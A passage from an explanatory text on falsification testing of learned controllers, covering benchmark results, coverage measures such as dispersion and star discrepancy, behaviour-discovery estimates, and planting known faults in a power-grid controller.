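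| The last two of five cars keep returning to a minimum gap | none | none | 8 (523) | 8 (44) |
| Third requirement for the floating magnet | 8 (457) | 10 (142) | none | not reported |

The organisers could not confirm ARIsTEO's results for the magnet. CRLFal had a budget of only 100 simulations per attempt.

In 15,000 attempts, random sampling found no violation of the car-gap requirement. By the rule of three, fewer than 0.02% of randomly drawn inputs violate it. This is consistent with CRLFal's success in finding violations, because a failure can be very rare under random inputs and still be easy for the right search to find.

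Several algorithms can also miss the same failures if they use the same score. In the four-line grid, scoring by line margin led one method after another towards heavy demand. A tester should therefore vary the score and the input format as well as the algorithm.

### Measuring coverage

Coverage measures how thoroughly a set of tests fills the space of possible disturbances. Corso and colleagues describe one such measure, *dispersion*, which is the radius of the largest ball in that space that contains no test. The six demands tested earlier were 5 MW apart, so their dispersion is 2.5 MW, and the fatal band can lie between two of them. To guarantee that every 2 MW band contains a test, the dispersion must be 1 MW or less, which takes 13 evenly spaced tests.

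Because dispersion is hard to compute with many variables, some testers average it over a grid of $n$ reference points with spacing $\delta$. If $d_j$ is the distance from point $j$ to the nearest test, coverage is

$$C = 1 - \frac{1}{n\delta}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\min(d_j, \delta).$$

Coverage depends heavily on the spacing of the reference points. With points every 5 MW, the six trials have 100% coverage, because each point has a trial on it. With points every 1 MW, their coverage is 23%. A tester who reports coverage should therefore also report the spacing.

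Another measure, *star discrepancy*, compares the share of tests in each region with the region's share of the whole space. It is zero when coverage is perfectly even. The local search that started at 100 MW tested only demands from 99 to 115 MW. That region contains all of the search's tests but only 64% of the range, so the difference is 0.36.

Coverage of system states may also never approach 100%, because some states may be unreachable. Corso and colleagues mention *growth*, the increase in coverage per additional test, as an alternative signal for when to stop. But growth also falls when a search is stuck, so it is most useful alongside a random baseline.

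A tester can also count distinct behaviours, such as the controller's switching patterns. *STADS* (2018) treats software testing like a biologist's species count, and estimates the chance that further testing will reveal something new. A standard estimate is the number of behaviours seen exactly once, divided by the number of runs. If 12 switching patterns appeared once each in 1,000 random grid simulations, the chance of a new pattern in the next run would be about 1.2%.

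For adaptive software tests, *STADS* found that such estimates were most biased in the first 12 hours, when discoveries came quickly, and that the bias shrank as discoveries slowed. A new behaviour is not necessarily a failure, but if a controller never opened a line during testing, the tests did not cover the action that causes the blackout in the four-line grid.

### Planting known faults

The most direct way to check a search is to see whether it finds failures the tester already knows about. Software testers do this with *mutation analysis*, in which they make many small changes to a program and count how many of the resulting faults the tests detect. *Mutation Analysis* (2022) argues that the number left undetected is the best available indicator of how many real defects remain. Testers can use this number to rank test campaigns, but it does not directly give the number of real defects.

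A tester could override the choice of a grid controller's network in selected situations. In the four-line grid, the tester could remove the original mistake, make the controller open a line in some other 2 MW band of demand, and run the search. The tester would then repeat this with bands at many different demands.

If these faults were placed at random, the local search that starts at 100 MW would find about 70% of them. It would find every band centred above 98 MW and none below. The overall detection rate would hide this failure at lower demand, but a breakdown by demand would reveal it. Repeating the exercise with narrower bands would show how small a fault the search can reliably find.

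The planted faults have to resemble real ones for the detection rate to be informative. *Mutation Analysis* cites evidence that small changes to program code are representative of real bugs, but a trained network's mistakes do not come from errors in its code. A tester could instead retrain the controller on data that leave out low demand or certain outages, which may produce more realistic mistakes. Those mistakes would be harder to count because the tester would not know in advance exactly where they were.
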